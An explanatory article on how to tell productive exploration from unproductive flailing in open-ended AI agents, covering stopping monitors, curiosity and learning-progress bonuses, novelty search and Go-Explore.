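# Telling productive exploration from aimless flailing in open-ended agents

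## What has to be told apart, and why it is hard to tell in time

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that pursues a goal by choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again. Examples include a program that learns a video game by playing it and a language model that edits and runs code until a bug is gone. An agent is open-ended when its goal leaves open which steps to take, and often how many. Such an agent can work for hours without visible results. Some of that time may go into exploration that helps later, and some may go into flailing, which uses up the budget and helps with nothing. Whoever pays for the run would like to know which it is before the budget runs out.

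The basic vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent acts in an environment, and the condition of that environment at a given moment is its state. The agent usually sees only part of the state, so *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, distinguishes the hidden state from the observation the agent receives after each action. For example, when a coding agent observes an error message, the state also includes the faulty line that caused it. The recorded sequence of actions and observations is called the trajectory, and an outside observer normally has little other evidence.

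Reward is often a poor guide while the work is going on. A sparse reward is a success signal that arrives rarely, often only at the end, as when a coding agent works for a hundred steps and then passes or fails a set of hidden tests. Until then, good and bad work both receive zero reward. At every step, the agent has to choose between exploiting what it already knows (taking the action that has worked best so far) and exploring (trying something whose result it cannot yet predict). Exploring takes effort now and brings reward later, if at all, so we should expect stretches without reward even from an agent that is exploring well.

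### Exploration that improves later decisions

Productive exploration has not yet reached the goal but yields information or options that improve later decisions, including the decision to stop. Flailing uses up budget without improving later decisions. The most obvious form is a loop, in which the same action keeps returning the same observation. But an agent can also flail without repeating itself. A coding agent might rename variables, reformat a file, and reinstall a package unrelated to the bug, and still have no better information about where to look.

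The idea of judging an activity by the decisions it improves is old in decision theory. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the value of information as the benefit of resolving an uncertainty before having to choose. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied similar reasoning to thinking itself. In their theory, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in decision quality from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all that computing. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) states the rule that an agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has positive value.

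The value of exploration can be measured directly, at least in a laboratory. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) lets a language model explore an environment without a task, then gives a second, fixed model a task in that environment. The exploration's value is the difference between the second model's success rates with and without it. When the exploration was poor, this difference was sometimes negative.

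### Ten modules and one bug

Suppose a program misbehaves. Each of ten modules has a 5% chance of containing the bug, and there is a 50% chance that the bug is somewhere else, such as in a configuration file. For each module, the agent has a test that always finds the bug if it is there. The agent tests four modules and finds no bug in any of them.

The new numbers assume twenty equally likely hiding places, one in each of the ten modules and ten elsewhere. After four clean tests, sixteen places remain, six of them in modules. The chance that the next test finds the bug is then 1 in 16, or 6.25%, up from 5%. The chance that the bug is in any module is 6 in 16, or 37.5%, down from 50%. After *i* clean tests, the two chances are 1/(20 − *i*) and (10 − *i*)/(20 − *i*). The first rises and the second falls until both equal 1 in 11, when one module is left.

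Suppose the agent uses its fifth test on a module it has already cleared. The result is certain beforehand, so the test rules out nothing and the two chances stay at 6.25% and 37.5%. A fifth clean test on a fresh module would have moved them to 6.7% and 33.3%. In both cases the agent has run five tests and found no bug, so measuring its success so far would not distinguish them.

So an agent can lose confidence while doing good work. An agent that looks for a bug by testing new modules has more reason, with each clean test, to doubt that it is looking in the right place, but it is still right to run the tests. Ruling out a module is also a result, because it improves the odds on the next test, and ten clean tests establish that the bug lies elsewhere.

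Suppose each test costs $1, and ignore the value of learning that the modules are clean. An agent that keeps testing until it finds the bug or has tried all ten modules will run 7.75 tests on average and find the bug half the time, so the search is worth starting if finding the bug is worth more than $15.50. The first test alone has a 5% chance of finding the bug, so it would be worth running only if finding the bug were worth more than $20. If finding the bug is worth $18, the full search is justified even though the first test alone is not, which is why the definition of the value of a computation includes the phrase about continuing optimally. Each clean test improves the odds on the next one, so an agent that was right to start is right to continue through all ten modules if it hasn't yet found the bug.

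People find this hard. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) gave 61 students puzzles with the same structure. In one, a letter has an 80% chance of being in a desk, and is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. After four drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped to two in three, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from one in ten to one in six. Only 12 of the 61 students got both directions right, and nobody got the numbers right. Most answers held one of the two chances fixed. Some students insisted that the desk had an 80% chance "and that's it!", which ignores the evidence from the empty drawers. Others subtracted ten points for each empty drawer, which lowers the estimate too fast. (In the ten-module case, the same mistake gives 30% after four tests instead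 of 37.5%.) Falk and colleagues note that people who overrate their chances waste time on a futile search, while people who underrate them give up too early.

One of the example's two assumptions is that the agent remembers what it has tested. Falk and colleagues also consider a searcher who forgets which drawers were empty and may open them again. For that searcher, each empty drawer lowers both the chance that the item is in any of the drawers and the chance that the next drawer holds it. If an agent tests ten modules at random and forgets each result, then after four clean tests there is a 39.6% chance that the bug is in some module, but only a 4% chance that the next random test finds it.

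The other assumption is that the tests are reliable. If a test catches the bug only 80% of the time, a module that has passed once may still contain the bug, and testing it again is one fifth as likely to find it as testing a fresh module. Repetition is therefore a sign of flailing only to the extent that the observer can predict the result. Noise can make repetition more valuable than in this example. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) studies simulated laboratory campaigns in which each measurement is noisy, so a high reading may mean a good candidate or a lucky draw. Re-testing a promising candidate is sensible there, up to a point. Three of the five language models in the study went past that point and spent most of the budget on re-tests.

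### What an observer can know during a run

The ten-module problem also comes with a list of possible locations and a probability for each, which real tasks seldom provide. An agent looking for a proof, or for the cause of an intermittent crash in a large codebase, has no such list, and neither does the person watching it. That person has to rely on indirect signs, some of which become available later than others.

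Some criteria need only the trajectory so far, such as how many of the last twenty actions were repeats, while others need the outcome, such as whether the patch passed or how long the whole run took. It is easy to confuse the two. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, point out that some methods for scoring a coding agent's trajectory compare it with several successful runs on the same issue. This is a good way to study failure afterwards, but a new issue has no successful runs to compare with.

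Outcomes can still show which early signs deserve trust. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let agents run to the end without a budget limit. They then show the model the start of each run, cut off at successive turns, and ask how much more the task will need or whether it is impossible. They score each answer against what actually happened. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also use finished runs, labelling the earlier steps of each with its eventual result to train a small monitor. At run time the monitor reads only the step count and the last three actions and observations. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are limited, because a run that failed might have recovered had it continued differently.

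A failed outcome also does not show whether the time was wasted. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis that found 54.9% of failing coding runs to be structurally close to processes known to work. In their own experiment, a monitor stopped runs that looked likely to fail, and the same model tried again from scratch. Plain restarts barely changed the share of issues solved (66.8%, against 66.6% with no stopping). When the new attempt could also inspect and reuse the code edits of the stopped one, the share rose to 71.8%. Something in the abandoned work improved later decisions, which is closer to the definition of productive exploration than structural similarity is. Part of the gain may come from runs that the monitor was wrong to stop, since at this setting it could stop about a quarter of the runs that would have passed.

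Stopping an unproductive run earlier saves more, but the observer has less evidence to judge by. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with small language models in a crafting game and a simulated web shop. Predictors that used only simple signs of the agent's behaviour did barely better than chance after the first round and became informative around the third or fourth, by which time more than a third of the runs had ended. Predictors that used the model's internal activations did much better from the first round, but an outside observer often has no access to those.

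### Two ways to get stopping wrong

A false stop ends a run that would have succeeded. A false continuation lets a run go on when it will neither succeed nor teach anything. Lin and colleagues use the terms "false abort" and "false continue", but their "false continue" covers every failing run that nobody stops, including one that turns up something useful. A related problem is continuing after success. *Termination Lag* (2026) deals with coding agents that keep working after they have a correct patch, and cites evidence that later edits can destroy it.

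Continuing a run that will fail wastes at most the rest of its budget. Stopping a run that would have succeeded loses the success and everything already spent on it. How bad that is depends on what the success was worth and whether another attempt could replace it. If solving the task is worth twenty times the resources needed to finish the run, continuing is worthwhile at any chance of success above 5%. The threshold is much higher if a new attempt would need few resources and would probably succeed.

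Letting a run go on too long is easier to notice than stopping a good one. A run that goes on too long eventually fails visibly, but nobody sees how a stopped run would have ended, so the success rate falls and no single case shows why. Ruan and colleagues add that the risk of stopping good runs accumulates, because a good run has to pass every check. Two checks that each pass 98% of good runs will together pass 98% if they reject the same ones, but only 96% if they reject different ones. Ten such checks could together pass as few as 80%.

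Liang and colleagues calculate that stopping runs early lowers the cost per solved task only if the share of running costs saved exceeds the monitoring cost, as a share of the same total, plus the share of successes lost. Claude Opus 5, used as a monitor on a benchmark of real software issues, was the best in the study at telling failing runs from successful ones. It avoided 16% of the running costs, but the monitoring cost 44.9% of them, so the cost per solved task rose by about a third. On a harder benchmark, Liang and colleagues' own cheap monitor cut the cost per solved task by 24%, but it stopped 40 of the 144 runs that would have passed. That may be a good trade for someone with thousands of interchangeable tasks, but it isn't for someone who needed those 40 solved.

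Intervening without ending the run carries the same two risks. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) considers a monitor that undoes an agent's last action or adds a warning. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail if left alone, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it ruins. The success rate changes by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*. The paper's monitor predicted failure very well, but it still lowered one model's success rate by 26 percentage points. Simply stopping a run is the case where *r* is zero, so it can only lower the number of successes, and any benefit has to come from using the saved budget elsewhere.

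### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have looked at several possible signs of whether exploration is productive. Novelty is how different a state or behaviour is from those already recorded. Learning progress is how fast an agent's prediction errors, or its failures in some activity, are falling. A heuristic, in automated planning, is an estimate of the distance to the goal, which should shrink as the work advances. Repetition is the recurrence of the same actions and observations, which an observer can count without understanding the task. Self-assessment is the agent's own judgement of how close it is to the goal, or of whether to continue. Later performance is how much better the agent does afterwards because it explored, so it can't be measured in time to help the run that produced it.

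## A curious agent and a noisy television

Exploration that brings no reward for a long time is hard to teach as well as hard to judge. Suppose an agent must choose correctly between left and right 20 times in a row and receives a reward only at the end. Choosing at random, it would succeed about once in a million attempts, and until the first success a reinforcement learning algorithm has nothing to learn from. A person can write extra rewards by hand, such as a point for each new door, but must write new ones for every task. The alternative is an intrinsic reward, which the agent gets for exploring, whether or not it succeeds at its task.

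An obvious way to encourage exploration is to reward surprise. An agent is usually bad at predicting what will happen in places it has rarely visited, so a bonus for wrong predictions tends to lead it to new places. As its predictions for a place improve, the bonus there shrinks and the agent moves on.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, compute the bonus with two neural networks. The first turns each image *x* that the agent sees into a list of numbers φ(*x*), the image's features. The second, called the forward model, takes the current image and the agent's action *a* and predicts the features of the next image. Once the agent has acted, its bonus is the squared distance between the prediction *f* and what it actually saw:

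bonus = ‖*f*(*x*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − φ(*x*ₜ₊₁)‖²

If the forward model predicts the features (0.2, 0.9) and the next image has the features (0.5, 0.5), the bonus is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. The model trains on the same steps, so the bonus for familiar steps keeps shrinking.

Burda and colleagues trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments, mostly video games, and hid both the score and the signal that a game had ended. With one choice of features, the agents scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games. They learned to avoid dying, because dying sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues think the agents scored well partly because designers lay out their games so that a player who looks for new things also scores points. Where the score had little to do with novelty, as in *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse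 than a random one.

### Nine rooms and a television

The same study tested the bonus on a task with a sparse reward. The agent started in one room of a nine-room maze and received a reward only for reaching the room furthest away. It could move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees, or do nothing. Agents with the bonus typically learned to reach the goal every time, while no agent without it ever found the goal.

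Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. This recreated a familiar thought experiment in which an agent that seeks surprise finds a screen of unpredictable images and never leaves it. The television drastically slowed learning, but in some of the longer runs the agent eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

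The bonus for surprise should fade as the model learns, but no model can learn which channel a random switch will bring. Even a perfect model would keep making errors, so the agent would keep earning the bonus from the television. One of the two kinds of features in the experiment concentrates on what the agent can affect, so in principle it should filter out a television that plays by itself. But this agent has a remote control, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that the filtering fails when the agent's own actions cause the noise.

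Watching the television is flailing by the definition in the previous section. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024), a paper on intrinsic rewards, makes the same point in terms of decision theory, where watching adds no value of information even though the prediction error stays high. Burda and colleagues note that a predictable event can look as unpredictable as random noise if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple, or information is missing. For a coding agent, a test that fails intermittently for reasons outside the code could be such a television. Each run might return something different, so an observer who counted only exact repeats would see no loop.

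### Rewarding the fall in error

Schmidhuber described both the problem and a solution in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), 27 years before the experiment. He observed that an agent rewarded for its prediction errors will concentrate on whatever is inherently unpredictable. He proposed rewarding improvement in the predictions instead, so that the agent wastes little time on what it already knows or cannot expect to learn. In a simulated world with 100 states, where only some reactions were random, prediction error fell up to ten times faster with this reward than with random search.

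The quantity that such an agent maximises is its learning progress. In its simplest form, this is a difference between two averages:

learning progress = average earlier error − average recent error

Suppose an agent can choose among three activities, and we know its average prediction error in each over an earlier period and a more recent one.

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
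|---|---|---|---|
| Known room | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Television | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| New maze | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

An agent that seeks surprise goes to the television, where its recent error is highest, while one that seeks learning progress goes to the maze. Once the second agent knows the maze, its error there levels off, progress drops to zero, and it leaves. The known room and the television get the same progress score because the agent already predicts the room well and can't learn to predict the television. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) illustrates these two extremes with an agent that always stays in the dark and an agent in front of a screen of white noise. To tell why progress has stopped, an observer also has to check the error. At 0.02 the agent has probably finished learning, whereas at 0.90 it has learned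 almost nothing.

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) apply the idea to robots and warn that a robot rewarded for surprise might keep running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of physics, but the robot does not know enough about its body and the wall to predict it.

They also found that comparing recent errors with earlier ones can show false progress if the agent changes activity in between. In the example above, when the agent stops watching the television and walks into the known room, its error falls from 0.90 to 0.02. This counts as progress of 0.88, nearly six times the real progress in the maze, although the agent has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues therefore compare each error with errors in similar situations, even if those are older. They tested this with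 a physical robot on a baby's play mat. The robot began with easy things to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided situations in which it could learn nothing.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, turned learning progress into a bonus for modern agents that work from images. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, runs as follows:

1. At each step, a forward model predicts the next observation. The agent then acts and records the logarithm of the model's mean squared error.
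2. At regular intervals, the forward model trains on the observations the agent has collected.
3. At the same time, a second network trains on the recorded errors. It learns to estimate how wrong the previous version of the forward model would have been for a given observation and action.
4. The bonus for each new step is that estimate minus the current model's actual error.

In front of a television, the new model is as wrong as the old one would have been, so the bonus is close to zero. The second network averages out lucky predictions by the old model. A simpler method would keep a copy of the old model and compare the two on the same observation, but a single old prediction can be right by luck, which makes the new model seem worse even though it has learned something. Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that the bonus is zero exactly when the model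 has gained no information.

A side effect of the logarithm is that the bonus depends on proportional improvement. If the errors in the table were mean squared errors, a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 in the maze would produce the same bonus as a fall from 0.02 to 0.015 in the known room.

Hou and colleagues compared Learning Progress Monitoring with six other methods, including rewards for surprise, for disagreement among several models, and for novelty. One test used three versions of a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 possible states. One version had no noise, one had a wall of flickering pixels, and in one the idle action replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited an average of 1,348 states across the three versions, 7.6% more than with the next-best method. In the maze without noise, though, a novelty bonus did slightly better.

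The drawback of resisting noise was clearer in MountainCar, a driving task where the researchers measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Surprise, using features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring came fifth of the seven methods. With noise it came first, but its lead over disagreement among models was small given how much the five runs varied. Surprise did far worse with noise, by much too large a margin to be luck. In three Atari games, each played with and without noise, Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest score in four of the six cases. The best method on the ordinary version of *Space Invaders* scored zero with noise, while Learning Progress Monitoring's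 score fell by 3.9%. So learning progress is most useful when some of what the agent sees is unlearnable, and agents with simpler bonuses can explore more when there is no noise.

### Do people track their own progress?

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) gave 382 people an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player saw a member of one family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and learned the answer. The food followed a rule in three of the families, though some rules were harder to find than others, and was random in the fourth. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 turns in which they could choose the family themselves.

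Ten and colleagues told about half of the players to learn as much as possible about all four families for a test at the end. Those players spent 36.9% of their turns on the random family, well above the 25% expected from choosing evenly. Players without a goal spent 23.4%. The goal somewhat improved players' final scores overall, but it also led some of them to work hard at something they could not learn.

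The researchers fitted a model to each player's choices. It scored each family by a weighted sum of the player's success rate and learning progress over the last 15 turns with that family. For more than 70% of players, this model fitted better than a model with only one of the two terms or a model of random choice. Ten and colleagues also found that 64% of the players who mainly followed progress mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly went where they made the most errors. The researchers grouped players by the choices they had made, so some other difference between the groups might explain part of the gap.

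In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and Mars studied a choice closer to deciding when to stop. People could stay in an environment or leave for another, and they were more likely to stay when they were making more progress there.

### A language model with 25,000 goals

Learning progress can also be measured with success rates instead of prediction errors. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) did this for a small language model that learned by trial and error in a text game. Its goals ranged from picking up an object to growing a plant, a herbivore or a carnivore, with each kind of growing dependent on the one before. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something they required, such as water, and only 0.1% involved carnivores.

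The agent has too many goals to attempt each one often enough to measure its progress. MAGELLAN therefore trains a second copy of the language model to predict the agent's chance of success on a given goal. It also keeps older versions of this predictor, and measures learning progress on a goal as the difference between the current prediction and an older one. The agent practises each goal in proportion to this difference. Because the predictor makes similar predictions for similar goals, an attempt to grow one plant also changes the estimates for other plants.

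Over 500,000 attempts, MAGELLAN's agent reached a success rate of at least 90% on every kind of achievable goal. An agent that tracked its progress on each goal separately never mastered the goals involving carnivores. The only method that learned faster than MAGELLAN used groups of goals that experts had sorted beforehand, with all the impossible ones together.

Gaven and colleagues use learning progress to decide what a model should practise during training. Most deployed language-model agents do not change their weights between steps, and they attempt a single task once. To measure such an agent's learning progress, an observer would need a series of predictions to score. The observer could, for example, ask the agent to predict the result of each test before running it.

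### Zero progress before a breakthrough

An agent often shows no improvement on a hard skill at first. If its success rate on a goal was zero last week and is zero today, its learning progress is also zero, whether the goal is impossible or the agent is about to learn it. In one run that Gaven and colleagues followed, the agent had mastered picking up objects and growing plants after 50,000 attempts, and its learning progress was zero on every goal. After 150,000 attempts, it was making rapid progress on goals involving carnivores. An observer who stopped the run at 50,000 attempts because nothing was improving would have stopped it too early.

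Hou and colleagues saw a similar pattern in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which points are very rare. The agent's bonus gradually declined, then jumped when the agent entered a part of the game it had not seen before, at around 20 million steps.

One reply is to keep trying things at random. MAGELLAN's agent chooses all its goals at random at first, and a fifth of them later on. This works slowly when the valuable goals are rare. If the agent spends the rest of its time on other goals where it is making progress, a carnivore goal comes up in about one attempt in 5,000. Choosing at random among the experts' five groups, rather than among individual goals, raises the chance of landing on carnivores from one in a thousand to one in five. But the experts knew which goals were impossible, which is what an observer of a real task would like to find out.

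A finer measure may also show progress earlier. An agent that has never grown a lion may still be getting better at growing the herbivore it needs first. But a finer measure helps only if someone knows the intermediate steps.

### How far back to look

Measured learning progress also depends on how many attempts go into each average. If a person guesses at random between two answers, there is a 25% chance that their success rate over ten guesses will be at least 20 percentage points higher than over the previous ten. With 100 guesses in each period, that chance falls to about 0.3%, but the observer has to wait for 200 guesses.

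Longer periods also take longer to show that learning has stopped. Suppose the error in the maze over four successive periods is 0.60, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.45. The average is 0.525 for the first two periods and 0.45 for the last two, so learning progress is still 0.075 even though the error has not fallen since the second period.

In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested the shortest possible comparison, between the model's error on an observation just before and just after training on it. Each agent moved around a grid in which half of the cells always showed the same pattern and the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well each agent's model predicted the learnable half.

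| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| Learning progress over one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimated noise level | 1.86 |

Learning progress did far better than surprise but worse than random movement, which does well here because the grid has no obstacles. The last row shows Bhaskara and Wang's own method, in which a separate network learns to estimate how much error will remain in each cell after training. The agent's bonus is its current error minus that estimate. For the television in the earlier example, the bonus would be 0.90 − 0.90, or zero. For the maze, if the network estimated a remaining error of 0.05, it would be 0.45 − 0.05, or 0.40.

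This avoids having to choose a period, but it doesn't solve the problem of breakthroughs. The network learns from the model's actual errors, so if the model is stuck on something learnable, the network will learn to treat the remaining error as noise. Bhaskara and Wang regard this as an advantage because it directs the agent towards what it can learn in practice, but it is less useful for judging whether a stuck agent will recover.

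Researchers disagree on whether learning progress should have a sign. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that rising errors should also attract exploration, because they can mean that the task has changed or that the agent is forgetting. In an experiment they cite, people made exploratory responses 5% of the time in a stable task and 40% three or four trials after the task changed. MAGELLAN uses absolute values for the same reason. Absolute values make sense for deciding what to practise next, but someone deciding whether to continue a run also needs the sign, because an error that rises from 0.45 to 0.60 has the same absolute change as one that falls from 0.60 to 0.45.

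### Learning something irrelevant

Suppose the television in the maze showed chess lessons instead of random channels. The agent's predictions would improve with every lesson, so its learning progress would be high, but it would be no closer to the ninth room. Learning progress distinguishes what the agent can learn from what it can't, but it doesn't measure whether what the agent learns matters for the goal.

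Chartouny and colleagues dispute this criticism, which they found in a review of curiosity research. They point out that people and machines use learning progress to choose increasingly difficult goals, and then achieve them. But they accept that a difference in prediction errors is the wrong measure here, and that researchers who study goals measure competence instead. Their reply therefore works when the agent measures progress on the goal itself or on known steps towards it. In MAGELLAN's game, every achievable goal counts as a success, so progress on any of them is useful by construction.

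Another response is to make the curiosity bonus small. In some of their Atari experiments, Burda and colleagues gave the bonus a weight of 0.01 and the game's reward a weight of 1. This keeps curiosity from outweighing the game's reward once the agent has found some. Until then, the game's reward is zero, so the bonus, however small, is all that distinguishes one action from another.

*BAMDP Shaping* suggests rewarding the agent for changes in its prediction error instead of for the error itself. The agent gains reward when it turns towards a television and loses it when it looks away, so it cannot keep collecting a bonus by watching. The same rule would limit its reward from the chess lessons. This protects the agent's training from a badly chosen bonus, but an observer still has to ask what the agent is getting better at. A coding agent that gets better at predicting how long each test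 will take is making learning progress, but it may be no closer to finding the bug.

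## Deceptive mazes and Montezuma's Revenge

Learning progress doesn't show whether what an agent is learning matters for its goal. Measuring how close the agent has come to the goal often solves this problem, but it fails when the route to the goal first leads away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers out. To get free, they have to push their fingers further in. An observer who measured progress by how far the fingers had come out would count that push as a setback.

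A goal like this is a deceptive objective, which means that moving closer to it, by the chosen measure, leads into a dead end. The states an agent has to pass through on the way to a goal are called stepping stones. Woolley (2012) points out that searches aimed at an objective rely on the stepping stones looking more and more like it, but often they don't.

### A maze with dead ends

Lehman and Stanley demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot in two mazes. The robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the rough direction of the goal, and a small neural network turned their readings into movements. An evolutionary algorithm searched for a network that could steer the robot to the goal within a time limit. It scored each network in a population and bred new ones from the highest scorers, with small random changes.

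The researchers compared three scores and kept everything else the same. The distance score was a constant minus the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal, so robots that ended closer scored higher. The novelty score ignored the goal and measured how far the robot had ended from where other robots had ended:

novelty(*x*) = (dist(*x*, μ₁) + dist(*x*, μ₂) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)) / *k*

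Here *x* is the robot's final position, μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* nearest final positions among robots in the current population and an archive, and dist is the squared distance between two positions. The archive holds earlier robots that were highly novel when they appeared. The third score was a random number, as a control.

Suppose the constant is 100 and *k* is 3. Robot A drives into a dead end and stops 10 units from the goal, with a wall in between. Other robots have already stopped 1, 2 and 2 units from that spot. Robot B sets off around the wall and runs out of time 60 units from the goal. The nearest recorded positions are 10, 12 and 14 units from where it stopped.

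| Robot | Distance score | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|
| A, in the dead end | 90 | 3 |
| B, on the way around | 40 | 147 |

The distance score is deceptive because it measures straight through walls, so evolution keeps breeding from A. B is on the right path but would have to go much further before its score passed 90, so its network will probably leave no descendants. Under the novelty score, robots that stop in the dead end score lower once a few others have stopped there.

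Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each maze, with up to 250,000 attempts per run. In the harder maze, the robot had to pass through areas with much lower distance scores to reach the goal.

| Score | Runs that solved the easier maze | Runs that solved the harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Distance | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the easier maze, the distance score worked but needed about 56,000 attempts on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty. In the harder maze, it did no better than a random score. In typical runs with the distance score, the robots' final positions clustered around the dead ends, while with novelty they spread fairly evenly through the maze. An observer could have seen this difference during the run without knowing the way to the goal.

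Novelty search also outperformed a search that rewarded distance when a two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for the others. To walk, a robot has to swing its legs rhythmically, but its first attempts make it fall over, and a distance score penalises the fall. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling, and once it has found the easy ones, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

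Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It does not select for improvements to a solution once it has found one, and it still has to check each attempt against the goal to determine when to stop. The experiments do show that a run can score poorly on a sensible measure of closeness to the goal and still be the one that succeeds.

### Losing a frontier

Novelty search keeps a record of what it has found, but agents that learn from an intrinsic reward usually don't. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) argues that this is one reason these agents did poorly on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player needs hundreds of precise actions between one reward and the next. The paper describes two ways such an agent can fail.

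The first is detachment, in which the agent loses track of a promising frontier. Suppose an agent starts between two mazes and gets a bonus for visiting new places. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze and explores all of it. Half of the west maze is still unexplored, but the agent has already collected the bonus along the path there and has probably forgotten the way. An observer would see the agent stop earning bonuses and might conclude that nothing was left to find.

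The second failure, derailment, happens when an agent tries to return to a frontier but doesn't reach it. Agents usually discover new things by mixing random actions into their behaviour, and they do this on the way back as well. If one action in 100 is random, and any random action spoils the route, an agent completes a route of 100 steps 37% of the time and a route of 300 steps only 5% of the time. So the agent explores a frontier less often the farther away it is.

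Go-Explore, the method that Ecoffet and colleagues built to fix both failures, keeps an archive of places and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a place from the archive, with a preference for those that it has seldom visited or that recently led somewhere new. Every place keeps some chance of selection.
2. It returns there without exploring on the way, in the simplest case by loading a saved state of the game.
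3. It explores from there with random actions.
4. It adds any new places to the archive, along with the route to each. If it has found a better route to a known place, it replaces the old one.

A game has too many distinct screens to store each as a separate place, so Go-Explore groups similar ones into cells. The simplest version shrinks each screen to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and puts screens that then look identical in the same cell. A second phase trains a neural network to imitate the best routes, so that it can also play when the game contains random disturbances.

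The results made a large impression at the time. These are the average scores in Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, a later version of the work:

| Player | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Pitfall* |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier algorithm | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore with shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |

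The rewards in *Pitfall* are deceptive as well as sparse. Many actions lose a few points, so earlier agents learned to stand still or pace near the start.

The same paper tests the archive more fairly with a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a shelf. Go-Explore reliably found ways to put the object on each of the four shelves. Another agent, which got a bonus for reaching rarely visited cells, never earned a reward despite training for 50 times as long. Both methods used the same cells to define what was new, so that definition can't explain the difference. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute the second agent's failure to derailment.

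An archive also makes a wrong decision to stop less harmful, because a person or the agent can later return to a line of work that Go-Explore has saved. A coding agent can do much the same by saving versions of its code, though it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

### Archives of programs

Language models now do much of this kind of search, and they usually store programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model modifies some of the better programs in a population and an evaluator runs and scores the results. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) explains how OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart, manages its archive. It sorts programs into cells by features such as their complexity and how much they differ from the others, and keeps the best program in each cell, so a mediocre program can survive if it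 is the best of its type. *RankEvolve* (2026), which uses a similar archive to find better algorithms for searching documents, explains that the search would quickly stall if it always modified the best program. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared cells with a plain list of the highest-scoring programs, and beat AlphaEvolve's results only with the cells.

Some language-model agents are based on Go-Explore. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) compares versions of it, and in some of them a language model reads the archive and chooses which saved state to return to.

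*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a stepping stone. Its system starts with one coding agent, which rewrites its own code to produce a new agent. Each new agent takes a coding test and enters an archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to produce the next one. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software issues that the best agent solved rose from 20% to 50%, with the same underlying language model throughout.

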